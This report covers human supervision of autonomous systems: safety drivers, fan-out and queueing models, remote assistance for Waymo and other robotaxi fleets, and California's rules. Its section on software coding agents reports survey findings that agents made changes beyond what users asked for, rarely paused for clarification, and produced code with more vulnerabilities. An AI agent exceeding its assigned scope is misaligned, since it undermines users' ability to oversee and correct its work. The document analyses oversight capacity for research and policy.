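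California requires one safety driver in each test car but no second person, so a company could put one trained person in each car, as Uber did in Tempe. The sections of its rules on test drivers do not require a camera facing the driver, and they limit working hours only for heavy trucks. A driver who watched television would be breaking the rules, but there might be nobody to notice.

### Industry guidance and cameras

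The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, published voluntary guidance in November 2019, the same month the NTSB adopted its report. AVSC (2019) recommends at least two people in the car during early-stage testing, so that the driver can concentrate on safety while the other person helps monitor the system and surroundings. It also recommends that both feel free to raise concerns, and it bans personal phones for both while the system is driving.

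AVSC wants companies to look for recruits who are interested in new technology but expect it to fail. Instructors should stage faults that the system cannot handle so that trainees practice taking over, but only on a closed course, never on public roads. Drivers should also take regular refresher courses, because they rarely use some of these skills in ordinary testing.

AVSC recommends two people only for early testing, which treats the second person mainly as a way to share a heavy workload. But it also warns that drivers must stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer, so a company that follows the guidance might remove the second person just as the driver's job becomes more monotonous. Removing the second person could still be reasonable if the car has become much safer, but an easier logging task alone doesn't justify it.

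SAE International, which sets engineering standards, later revised its own guidance to include AVSC's material. According to *J3018 202012* (2020), the revision also raised the document from an information report to a recommended practice. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) applies only to safety drivers inside the vehicle, so a company that moves its overseers to a control room needs other guidance.

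| | Uber before the crash | Uber after the crash | AVSC guidance | California, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per car | One | Two | At least two in early testing | One |
| Longest drive before a break | 4.5 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | No limit for ordinary cars |
| Checks on attention | Occasional video review | Immediate alerts | Immediate alerts or periodic review | No method specified |
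| Length of training | At least 3 weeks | At least 3 weeks | Not fixed | Not fixed |

Cameras that sound an alert can do part of a second person's job. Uber's later system should have caught the 26.5-second glance in Tempe, and a supervisor could then have stopped the trip. But in the last five seconds before the crash, the alert might have come too late. These cameras also don't detect road hazards, and they are less effective against daydreaming than against phone use and sleep.

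### Deciding to remove the safety driver

Before a company removes its safety drivers, it has to predict how the cars will behave without them, using records of trips when the drivers were present. For each takeover, engineers have to work out what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. A low number of takeovers suggests that the cars drive safely only if the drivers were paying attention.

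California requires a separate permit for testing without a driver in the car. The application must include a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The state may ask outside experts to review it. The company must also keep its permit for testing with safety drivers.

Tesla removed the safety monitors from its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, in stages. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* (2026) reports that monitors rode in the front passenger seat when the service opened in June 2025. This would not meet California's rule that test drivers sit in the driver's seat. Tesla was testing cars with nobody inside by December, and on January 22, 2026 it began carrying passengers without a monitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026).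 Only "a few" cars carried passengers without a monitor at first, according to a post by Tesla's head of AI quoted in Claims Journal (2026).

Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* describes videos of Tesla cars with safety monitors inside closely following the robotaxis that had none. A following car needs at least one person, so this stage would have saved no staff, but it did test the robotaxis without a monitor inside to intervene. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that by August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors.

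The public evidence is too thin to judge whether Tesla began unsupervised driving at the right time. TTNews reported that its Austin cars had nine crashes in six months of 2025, but that count is hard to interpret without the mileage and the causes. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) put the service's unsupervised driving at 380,000 miles in late July 2026 and more than a million by early September. Even a million miles without a fatal crash would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the fatal crash rate was below about three per million miles. Human drivers in the United States average a little over one death per 100 million miles. Minor crashes are common enough to provide evidence sooner, if the company reports them in enough detail to establish their causes.

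A company can usually put its safety drivers back if the evidence turns out badly, as Uber did with its second operators. That is harder with Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, which began carrying passengers in Austin on September 3, 2026. The next day, federal regulators said they were evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). Zoox had petitioned those regulators and received approval in July, whereas Tesla certified up to 1,000 Cybercabs itself (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

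## Calculating how many machines one person can supervise

One person can supervise several machines if each can safely run unattended for a while, which a test car can't. Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can supervise before performance falls below a set standard.

The simplest way to calculate fan-out uses two measurements. Neglect time is how long a machine can run without attention before its performance drops below the standard. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with one machine once attending to it. Suppose a machine runs for 10 minutes and then needs one minute of help. Each cycle lasts 11 minutes and takes one minute of the person's time, so the person can fit in 11 machines. In general:

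fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The extra 1 is the machine the person is dealing with while the others run. The formula describes a perfect timetable, in which each machine needs help just as the person finishes with the previous one, and the person never pauses.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), replaced neglect time with activity time, which is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command:

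fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

activity time = overlap × interaction time + neglect time

Overlap is the share of interaction time when the robot is also working. A car moves almost the whole time its driver is steering, so its overlap is about 1 and the two formulas agree. Because its neglect time is close to zero, its fan-out is about 1. A factory robot does nothing useful while someone sets it up, so its overlap is 0 and its fan-out is one lower than the basic formula gives. In the example above, one person could supervise 10 such machines instead of 11.

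Olsen and Wood made this change because they had trouble measuring neglect time. At first they put simulated robots in random places, gave them random goals and timed how long each robot took to arrive or get stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. People redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, and gave it short journeys because they didn't trust it with long ones.

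Interaction time can also change. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing and recalling take longer as the number of robots grows, so each added robot increases the time needed to deal with the others. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that returns diminished after about eight robots in Olsen and Wood's simulated search tasks.

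### Time that machines spend waiting

Machines that need help rarely get it at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, distinguish three kinds of waiting. A machine waits during the interaction, while the person works out what to do. It waits in a queue while the person helps another machine. It also waits if the person has lost situation awareness and has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell include waiting during the interaction in interaction time, and add the other two together as wait time:

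wait time = all queue waits + all waits from lost situation awareness

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1

With 10 minutes of neglect time, one minute of interaction and one minute of waiting, fan-out is 10 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1, or six machines. Without the waiting, it would be 11.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. The average wait was 82 seconds during interactions, 35 seconds in queues and 264 seconds from lost situation awareness. Including waits lowered the calculated capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software that helped the operator. The drop was 36 percent with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

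Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Some operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed their attention. Only three people used each version, so the comparison is weak, but it suggests that a display meant to reduce workload can also distract operators.

The corrected formula underestimates how many machines one person can supervise when machines have to queue. It counts each minute a machine waits as a minute of the person's time. This makes some sense when the person is idle and hasn't noticed a problem. But when a machine is in a queue, the person is busy with another machine, and the formula has already counted that minute.

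Standard queueing theory avoids counting waiting time twice. If requests come at random and help takes a minute on average, one person with eight machines is busy 66 percent of the time, and requests wait about a minute on average. With 11 machines, the average wait is just over two minutes. So if queueing is the only cause of a one-minute wait, one person can supervise eight machines, not six. Someone who sometimes fails to notice requests could supervise fewer.

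A deployer also can't measure wait time once and reuse it for a larger team of machines, because waits get longer as machines are added. The waits in the drone experiment apply to people supervising four drones.

### What the machine can do and what the person expects

Even a perfectly attentive person may return to a machine too early or too late. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, argue that neglect time mixes up how long the robot can work on its own with how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the number a person achieves falls further below that limit the more they misjudge that ability.

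Suppose a robot can work alone for 10 minutes before its performance falls below standard, and each check takes its overseer one minute. One person could then supervise 11 robots. An overseer who checks each robot after only four minutes can handle just five. If the overseer waits 15 minutes, the robot will have spent five minutes below standard.

In a study with human participants, Perkins and colleagues compared their model with the two most common earlier ones. Both earlier models overestimated fan-out, and the new one was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a different test setting.

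Better software may therefore not reduce staffing straight away. If engineers double the time a robot can work alone but overseers keep checking at the old interval, fan-out doesn't change. Overseers can learn to check less often, but a deployer that pushes them to do so may encourage automation complacency. Early checks can also be useful, since some of Olsen and Wood's users were steering robots away from real dead ends.

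Not every study finds that fan-out is an overestimate. In simulations of robots surveying an area, *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest workable team was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. The scheduling method prioritized the tasks that would let robots resume work soonest. This result is better evidence of what good scheduling makes possible than of what a distracted person would achieve.

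### Pools of people and sudden surges

Large fleets usually share a pool of overseers, so that any free person can take the next request. If 300 vehicles each need one minute of help an hour, they create 300 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep five people busy. With 59 minutes of neglect time and one of interaction, the basic formula gives a fan-out of 60, so 300 vehicles again need five overseers.

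Five overseers are too few because requests sometimes arrive close together, and overseers can't save idle time for busy periods. The table assumes that requests arrive independently and that handling times vary randomly around one minute.

| Overseers on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 35 seconds | 22% |
| 7 | 71% | 10 seconds | 4% |
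| 8 | 63% | 3 seconds | 1% |

Adding a seventh person cuts the average wait by 25 seconds, and adding an eighth cuts it by only about 6 more. Whether the eighth is worth paying for depends on where the vehicles wait, because a few seconds matter little in a parking lot but could matter a great deal on a railway crossing.

Sharing overseers also shortens waits without changing the ratio of people to machines. NASA slides list a long-term goal of four people overseeing 400 small delivery drones. If each person oversaw a separate group of 100 drones and was busy 60 percent of the time with one-minute requests, the average wait would be 90 seconds. Sharing all 400 drones among the four would cut that to about 11 seconds for the same total work. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, reports an experiment in which several operators shared robots and showed signs of spare capacity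 when they coordinated.

Sharing does not help if the whole pool is too small. Suppose a storm makes each of the 300 vehicles request help three times per hour of driving. The work now needs at least 15 people, so eight cannot catch up while the storm lasts. If vehicles stop when they request help, the queue at first grows by about seven a minute, and after half an hour about 110 vehicles are standing still. The queue eventually levels off with nearly half the fleet stopped, but only because stopped vehicles send no new requests.

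If the storm ends after half an hour, the eight overseers need about 25 more minutes to clear the backlog. Keeping the average wait at about four seconds during the storm would take 19 overseers.

Machines can also ask for help more selectively. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), robots chose whether to interrupt the operator or carry on without help. This reduced the team's idle time by up to 68 percent compared with a system in which every robot joined the queue and the operator served them in order. The drawback is that operators may never hear about some of the robots' mistakes.

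### How busy an overseer should be

Overseers can be overworked even when the queue is short. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the example of 300 vehicles, six overseers would be well over that level, seven just over it and eight under it.

A 70 percent limit on busy time makes more difference in large pools. In the earlier example of 6,000 driverless cars, 120 assistants kept waits rare but were busy 83 percent of the time. Keeping them at 70 percent would take 143 assistants. The limit may therefore determine the size of a large pool, though waiting times will usually determine the size of a small one.

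The 70 percent figure is better as a warning level than as a precise limit, because a minute spent approving an obvious detour adds as much to utilization as a minute spent working out why a vehicle has stopped on a railway crossing.

Too little work can also be a problem, because boredom and complacency can reduce situation awareness, as Cummings and Mitchell note. In an experiment with lightly loaded operators of simulated unmanned vehicles, people were distracted for most of the session, though their performance did not necessarily suffer. They also kept themselves much busier than the task required, and those who directed more of their attention to the task did better. This suggests that people with little to do will find something to occupy themselves, so it may make sense to give them useful work, but it doesn't establish a minimum level of utilization.

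Staffing for surges is difficult because the 19 people who could handle the storm would be busy only 26 percent of the time on an ordinary day. A deployer could instead keep eight on duty and give the other 11 work they can drop immediately, or take vehicles off the road before the storm arrives.

### Why experiments disagree

Published experiments differ widely on how many machines one person can supervise. Much of the variation comes from differences in the person's task and in what counts as failure.

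A study by NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology, described by Aerospace America, is at the low end. The researchers flew five drones at once, but each supervisor watched only one. They then simulated supervising several aircraft, asked operators for feedback, and showed them still mockups of a 10-vehicle display. Operators said that monitoring 10 would significantly reduce their attention to the rest of the control station. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to 10 would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new display.

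The limit of four comes from a consultant who attended the talk and recalled the speakers saying firmly that more than four would be problematic. The speakers' evidence was mostly what operators expected to find difficult, which is useful for designing a display but doesn't show at what number performance would fail. One of the researchers, Michael Politowicz, also said the results might not apply to every kind of drone operation.

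Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) are at the high end. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, they conclude that one person can. They studied a November 2021 exercise in a mock town at Fort Campbell, the final field exercise of a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two commanders took turns directing swarms of flying and ground robots. On the main days of data collection, a swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

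Commanders wore virtual-reality headsets and assigned tasks such as surveying a building, and software could choose the vehicles and plan their routes. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* compares this to a quarterback choosing a play. An algorithm estimated the commanders' workload from sensor readings of their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and classified 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates as overload. According to ZME Science, overload often occurred when commanders had to devise new tactics or reconsider assignments, and had less to do with the number of robots.

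Such a large swarm was possible because both commanders had been on the project since 2017 and other team members changed batteries, looked after the hardware and acted as safety spotters. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so Adams and colleagues could not measure visual workload and estimated it from a model, although looking at the display was a large part of the job.

More importantly, the commanders mostly supervised robots in groups. If it takes a minute to direct a group that then works alone for 10 minutes, the basic formula gives 11 groups per person, or 110 robots if each group has 10. This is consistent with Olsen and Wood's plateau of about eight, since their users gave goals to robots one by one. But Perkins (2025) found in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* that commanding groups makes it harder to monitor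 and direct individual machines.

That loss was acceptable in the exercise because a mission could still succeed after simulated enemies disabled many of the robots. It would be less acceptable for driverless taxis, which may be carrying passengers.

Computer models in ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) gave both high and low estimates of how many drones one person can supervise. ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the US Federal Aviation Administration, modeled one person supervising up to 100 delivery drones that flew independently, and up to 11 drones that worked together to start controlled fires along a ridge. For the delivery drones, the number in the air and the number launched at once had the most reliable effects on workload, but many of the effects were small. In the fire task, the modeled supervisor was often overloaded with only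 four drones, though the researchers thought, based on their field experience, that the model probably overestimated the workload.

The delivery result depends heavily on assumptions. The drones were highly autonomous, and the model covered only the cruising part of each flight. In the most favorable scenario, a different supervisor took over any drone with an unexpected problem. Industry experts told the researchers to expect about one such event per drone per week, or about 14 a day for 100 drones, most of which the drones would handle themselves.

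ASSURE also found too little data on people supervising more than 10 to 15 drones to build a workload model from experiments. It used a logarithmic function instead, so each extra drone added less workload than the one before. This may be realistic, but the finding that a supervisor could cope with many drones was partly built into the model. The project dropped its planned trials with people when it expanded the modeling, and according to the report, all the results must be checked in such trials.

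A deployer would learn the most from a test that used its own machines and measured delays and missed problems as well as workload. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* describes a similar simulation, in which one supervisor oversaw three aircraft and talked to air traffic controllers. Researchers measured response times, task delays, situation awareness and workload during routine flights and emergencies.

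### One person and many software agents

Fan-out models can also describe people who supervise software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as writing and running code. Neglect time is how long an agent works usefully on its own. Interaction time is how long the user takes to read the result, judge it and give the next instruction. If an agent works for 10 minutes and a proper review takes five, one person can supervise three agents.

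Unlike a robot crossing a field, an agent that works longer usually leaves more to review. If a better agent works for 10 hours and produces five hours of reviewing, neglect time is 60 times as long as before, but fan-out is still three. Tests and automatic checks can make reviewing faster, but so can skipping most of it. By the formula, a user who glances at each of the earlier agent's results for 30 seconds could handle 21 such agents, unless the performance standard also counts the errors that the user misses.

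The best evidence on what users do in practice comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns. In another 45.7 percent, they responded by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Most intervention therefore came after the agent had stopped, when the user reviewed its work.

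People may still watch an agent even when they don't interrupt it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 57 percent said they watched agents' output and intervened when needed. Anyone who watches an agent continuously has a neglect time of roughly zero, however long the agent could have worked alone, and so can supervise only one agent. The survey also found that the autonomy people gave their agents varied much more between developers than between types of work. A deployer that assigns everyone the same number of agents may therefore overload careful reviewers while careless ones appear to cope.

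Some users appear to check less as they delegate more. Baumann and colleagues found that the share of sessions in which agents wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code (code saved to the project) rose from under 20 percent in February to over 50 percent in recent months. Users in these sessions kept 65 percent of the agent's lines, compared with 56 percent when they and the agent wrote the code together. But the code written almost entirely by agents introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as the jointly written code.

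Keeping more code that is less secure suggests weaker checking but doesn't prove it. Users may hand over different kinds of projects, and some may be writing prototypes whose security matters little. Many users who let the agent write everything still corrected it in detail. The sessions also come from early adopters working on public projects, who may check more or less than employees do.

The three kinds of waiting have different consequences. When an agent has finished and is waiting for review, the queue usually causes little more than delay, but an agent that has misunderstood the task and is still working may do a lot of harm before anyone notices. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, and that one turn in a thousand lasted almost an hour.

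Developers want more of these pauses, particularly where they have seen agents go wrong. Among survey respondents who had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task, 66 percent wanted agents to check in when instructions were ambiguous. Among those who had intervened because an agent made changes beyond what they asked for, 59 percent wanted a check-in when the agent departed from the plan. Check-ins add interaction time and so reduce the number of agents one person can run, but they also let the user rely less on noticing mistakes while looking at something else.

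Counting the agents a person supervises is also becoming harder. In 48 percent of the sessions that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the main agent passed at least one task to another agent. Like the swarm commander, the user directs a group and may see little of what each member does. A deployer that limits employees to three agents each therefore needs to specify whether these additional agents count. It could also base the limit on the amount of work that needs review, and plant known errors to measure how much a person can review before starting to miss them.

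## Remote assistants for driverless fleets

When a driverless taxi's software can't confidently choose what to do, it sends a request to a remote assistant. One assistant can serve many cars because most cars don't need help most of the time. But an assistant has to be free when a request arrives and has to answer it correctly. In the winter of 2025–26, Waymo had trouble with both the availability of assistants and the accuracy of their answers.

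### How a car asks for help

In a letter to Senator Markey, Samuel Wempe of Motional, another robotaxi company, describes what its cars do when something blocks their way, such as a truck parked at the exit of a hotel's pickup area. The car stops, contacts the control center in Las Vegas, and sends information about the scene and a plan for getting past. An agent there can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row. The car then checks the road again and moves only if it determines that the maneuver is safe. If the agent can't solve the problem, the car stays put and Motional may send someone to it.

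Waymo's cars also send requests for help when they could carry on without it. The software passes each request to an available agent certified for that type of question, which may be as simple as whether the car is clean. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and a US center, or 250 milliseconds for a center abroad. The agent's answer arrives within seconds, on average. Meanwhile, the car's software keeps working on the problem, and McNamara says it resolves the vast majority of requests before the agent answers. The agent then returns to the pool.

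A car can check a suggested route against what its sensors detect. McNamara gives the example of a Waymo that delayed following an agent's route because a cyclist was about to cross it. An agent's answer to a factual question is much harder to check, because the car sends the question when its software is uncertain. Nalevanko assured Markey that a Zoox robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but that safeguard only helps when the car's system has perceived its surroundings correctly.

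None of the companies relies on assistants to prevent imminent collisions. When a Waymo car hit a child at low speed in Santa Monica, California, the car braked by itself. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. Waymo assigns this kind of work to its collision team, whose members are all senior agents in the United States.

### Where advice becomes driving

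Under the California DMV's rules, anyone who does even part of the driving remotely in real time is a remote driver. The distinction between remote drivers and remote assistants matters for staffing because a driver has to attend to one vehicle continuously and needs a fast connection, while an assistant can help one car and move on to the next.

Of the seven companies Markey questioned, only Tesla said its staff may drive a car remotely in service. Karen Steakley of Tesla describes this as a last resort, for moving a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. The operator can take over only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and can't go faster than 10 miles per hour. In July 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* reported that Tesla had filed a crash report with federal regulators formally classed as a remote operator collision (Walford, 2026).

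Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close. If a car stops in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the steering held at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a single input can be enough to make someone a driver. He suggests that a Waymo asking for help might count, for those few tens of seconds, as a Level 2 vehicle, which a human driver must supervise. This seems to describe the work poorly, because a Level 2 driver has to watch the road throughout and an assistant sees only a short stretch of the trip. But he is right that advice can have the same effect as pressing a pedal, since if a car is waiting for a yes or a no before it moves, the person who answers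 decides whether it moves.

### Waymo's 70 agents

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty, roughly half of them in two cities in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. If one center fails, the system automatically sends its work to another.

The figure of 43 vehicles per agent covers Waymo's whole fleet of 3,000, including idle cars. Waymo also published its weekly mileage of four million miles, which is about 24,000 miles every hour across the fleet. If cars average 15 miles per hour, including stops at lights, about 1,600 are driving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. The ratio would be 17 per agent at an average of 20 miles per hour and 28 at 12 miles per hour. It will be higher at busy times unless Waymo also puts more agents on duty.

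The fleet had grown to around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles by October, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). The latest available count of agents, 70, is from February. With that many agents, each would cover 57 to 64 vehicles, but Waymo has probably changed its staffing since then. Keeping the ratio at 43 vehicles per agent would take about 93 to 105 agents.

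Waymo's figures also imply an upper limit on how much help its cars get. Seventy agents provide 4,200 minutes of work an hour, and 400,000 rides a week is about 2,400 an hour, so the average ride can't use more than about 1 minute and 45 seconds of an agent's time. The true figure must be lower, because agents spend some of their time waiting for requests or helping cars without passengers. The limit is too high to show how often cars request help. If an answer takes 30 seconds, the limit is consistent with three requests on every ride or with one request in a hundred rides.

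### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Markey's office wrote to the seven companies in February 2026 and followed up with further questions. Their answers differ on almost every point.

| Company | License required | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Training described | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US | Not given | Courses, shadowing, supervised practice | No |
| May Mobility | US | 100–140; 500 at worst | Multi-day course, simulation, then supervised work with live vehicles | No |
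| Motional | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 to the agent, 80 back | About 60 days | No |
| Nuro | US | 200 | Qualification program, no details | No |
| Tesla | US, held for at least 3 years | Not given | Classroom, behind the wheel, simulated cases | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | US or Philippine | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | Certification for each task, repeated every 6 months | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
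| Zoox | US | 333 at worst | Training to California's rules, no length given | No |

Markey's office criticizes Waymo for using agents without US licenses, who may not know American road rules. Waymo replies that it trains them on local rules and requires a Philippine license, a clean driving record and good English. A US license is some evidence that an agent knows the rules, but a driver who passed the test in one state may never have studied another state's rules. A company could learn more by testing every agent on the rules relevant to the questions they answer.

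The office also objects that signals take two-thirds longer to reach Waymo's overseas agents, but the difference is a tenth of a second and a person needs seconds to look at the scene and reply, so it matters little when the car is standing still. Delay is a more serious problem for remote driving. One study cited by the office found that it could become dangerous at 300 milliseconds, during which a car going 10 miles per hour travels more than four feet. Tesla, the only company that allows remote driving in service, gave no figure for its delay.

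Working hours vary as much as training. May Mobility's assistants take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus a half-hour lunch. Tesla's work for about 7.5 hours, with two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch. Aurora reported the longest shifts, at 12 hours. Waymo lets agents log out whenever they are tired, and the system reassigns their work. That is sensible if agents feel free to do it, but Waymo also measures how long each of them takes to handle a request.

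In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and spent several days at one of its centers. McNamara reports that Waymo's training and practices matched the industry's own guidance. That is more outside scrutiny than the other companies described, but he doesn't say whether the auditors tested how the control rooms would handle a sudden rush of requests.

### What the companies withheld

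All seven companies declined to disclose how often their cars request remote assistance. Waymo says the figures would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. May Mobility says companies measure requests differently, so comparisons would mislead. Both concerns are reasonable, but a common definition could address the second.

Outsiders can't tell whether Waymo has 43 vehicles per agent because its cars rarely need help or because it has hired too few people. To find out, they would need to know how often cars need help, how long agents spend on each request, how much requests cluster, and above all how long cars wait at the worst times.

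A count of requests to remote assistants would greatly exaggerate how much Waymo's cars depend on people if the cars resolve most of their questions themselves. A better measure would be how many of the assistants' answers changed what a car did. Markey's office also asked for that figure and didn't get it.

Motional instead reported that the share of its remote interactions that helped cars past unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent in 2022 to about 6 percent now. This may reflect a large reduction in work. If the number of other interactions stayed the same, the total fell by about 89 percent. But if the total stayed the same, the other kinds of interaction became more than nine times as common. Motional didn't say in its letter which is closer to the truth.

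### The wrong answer about a school bus

Just before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, came toward a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo stopped and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not yet give a probable cause.

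Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US license or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Both are concerns about overseas staff, but the NTSB places the agent in Novi, Michigan, so neither is likely to explain the mistake. The NTSB does not report what the agent saw on the screen, how long they took to answer, or whether they had been trained on this kind of question. Waymo screens applicants for color blindness and certifies them by type of request, so the agent had presumably passed a test for the task.

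The mistake shows the limits of the promise that a car will reject bad advice. Driving past the bus did not put the Waymo on course to hit anything it could detect, so a collision check might have found nothing wrong. The danger was that a child might step out from the bus, and the car had requested advice on whether it had to allow for that.

A company could handle questions about a school bus's signals differently from ordinary ones, because an agent who wrongly says that the signals are off may cause the car to hit a child, while the opposite mistake only makes the car wait longer than it needs to. Waymo could require two agents to agree, without seeing each other's answers, before a car passes a possible school bus. It could also let the car stay stopped until the bus leaves, though the car would then sometimes wait behind a parked bus.

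In December 2025, Waymo told NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, that its software had let cars that stopped for a school bus set off again too early (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The company said it had already updated the software on all the affected cars, which the NTSB counts as 3,067. But most of the incidents NHTSA has since reviewed happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate.

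It isn't clear how many of the other incidents involved an assistant. If most were software errors, hiring or training assistants would have done little to prevent them, because a car doesn't request help when its software has high confidence in a wrong decision. In the January case, the software stopped the car and requested help, as a company would want, but the assistant made things worse.

### The San Francisco blackout

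On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at intersections and in traffic, and the company suspended its service in the city.

Waymo confirmed a few days later that a surge of requests had created a backlog for its agents. Some of the delayed responses added to the congestion. The cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an agent a request for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo did not say how many requests there were or how long the cars waited.

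Even a short delay can do harm. If 700 cars each asked a 30-second question at the same moment, 70 otherwise idle agents would need five minutes to answer them all. A car stopped that long in an intersection can block a fire engine, though in a parking lot it would only be a nuisance. The companies' assurance that a car is safe while it waits for an answer is most reliable when few cars are waiting and they have somewhere to pull over.

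Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests rather than hire more agents, most of whom would be idle on other days. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was smaller, and would now give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This is probably cheaper than hiring more agents, and for dark traffic lights it may well be better. But people will check fewer of the cars' decisions, so the approach depends on the software being right when the cars cross without human confirmation.

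The school-bus case calls for the opposite remedy, an extra check on each answer. This would catch some mistakes but use up agents' time, which is scarce during a blackout. A company that wants both extra checks and enough agent time has to decide in advance which requests cars can stop sending when the control room is overloaded.

### California's rules for remote staff

California's 2026 testing rules treat remote drivers much like safety drivers. Under section 227.38, a company must give the DMV the name and license details of each remote driver, and the DMV issues a permit. Their driving records must meet the same standards as those of safety drivers. The company must describe what remote drivers may do, when they may do it and how it assigns them. It must also describe its assessments of fatigue risk and how it will reduce that risk. Remote drivers of heavy trucks are subject to truckers'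 limits on working hours and to drug testing.

Section 227.40 requires less of remote assistants. They need a valid driver's license, but the section doesn't specify where it must be issued or set a standard for their driving record. It also doesn't require a fatigue assessment, although assistants may work long shifts.

Both sections require training and certification by task. A recruit first learns about the automated system, the tools, and when to pass a problem to someone more senior. The company can then certify them for one type of request at a time, and must keep an up-to-date list of who is certified for what. This makes the pool of agents less flexible. If a blackout produces thousands of requests of one type, only the agents certified for that type can help.

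Section 227.40 requires companies to describe how they decide the number of agents on duty, but it sets no standard for the answer, so a company could describe a careful method and still have a long queue.

A 2024 draft of the DMV's rules asked for a maximum number of vehicles per assistant, which inspectors could have checked by counting. The adopted rules contain no such maximum for assistants, whereas Chinese guidelines set fixed ratios.

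After companies objected, the California DMV also dropped the permit requirement for remote assistants that it had formally proposed in April 2025. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department accepted the argument that assistants don't need permits because permits exist mainly to let it check driving records, and assistants don't drive. It added that individual permits would be a burden because assistants often join and leave companies.

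The argument about driving records is fairly strong. Someone with a spotless record could still misread a picture of a school bus, and certification for that task is a more relevant safeguard. But the argument doesn't justify leaving out a fatigue assessment, because a tired assistant can misread a picture as easily as a tired driver can miss a pedestrian.

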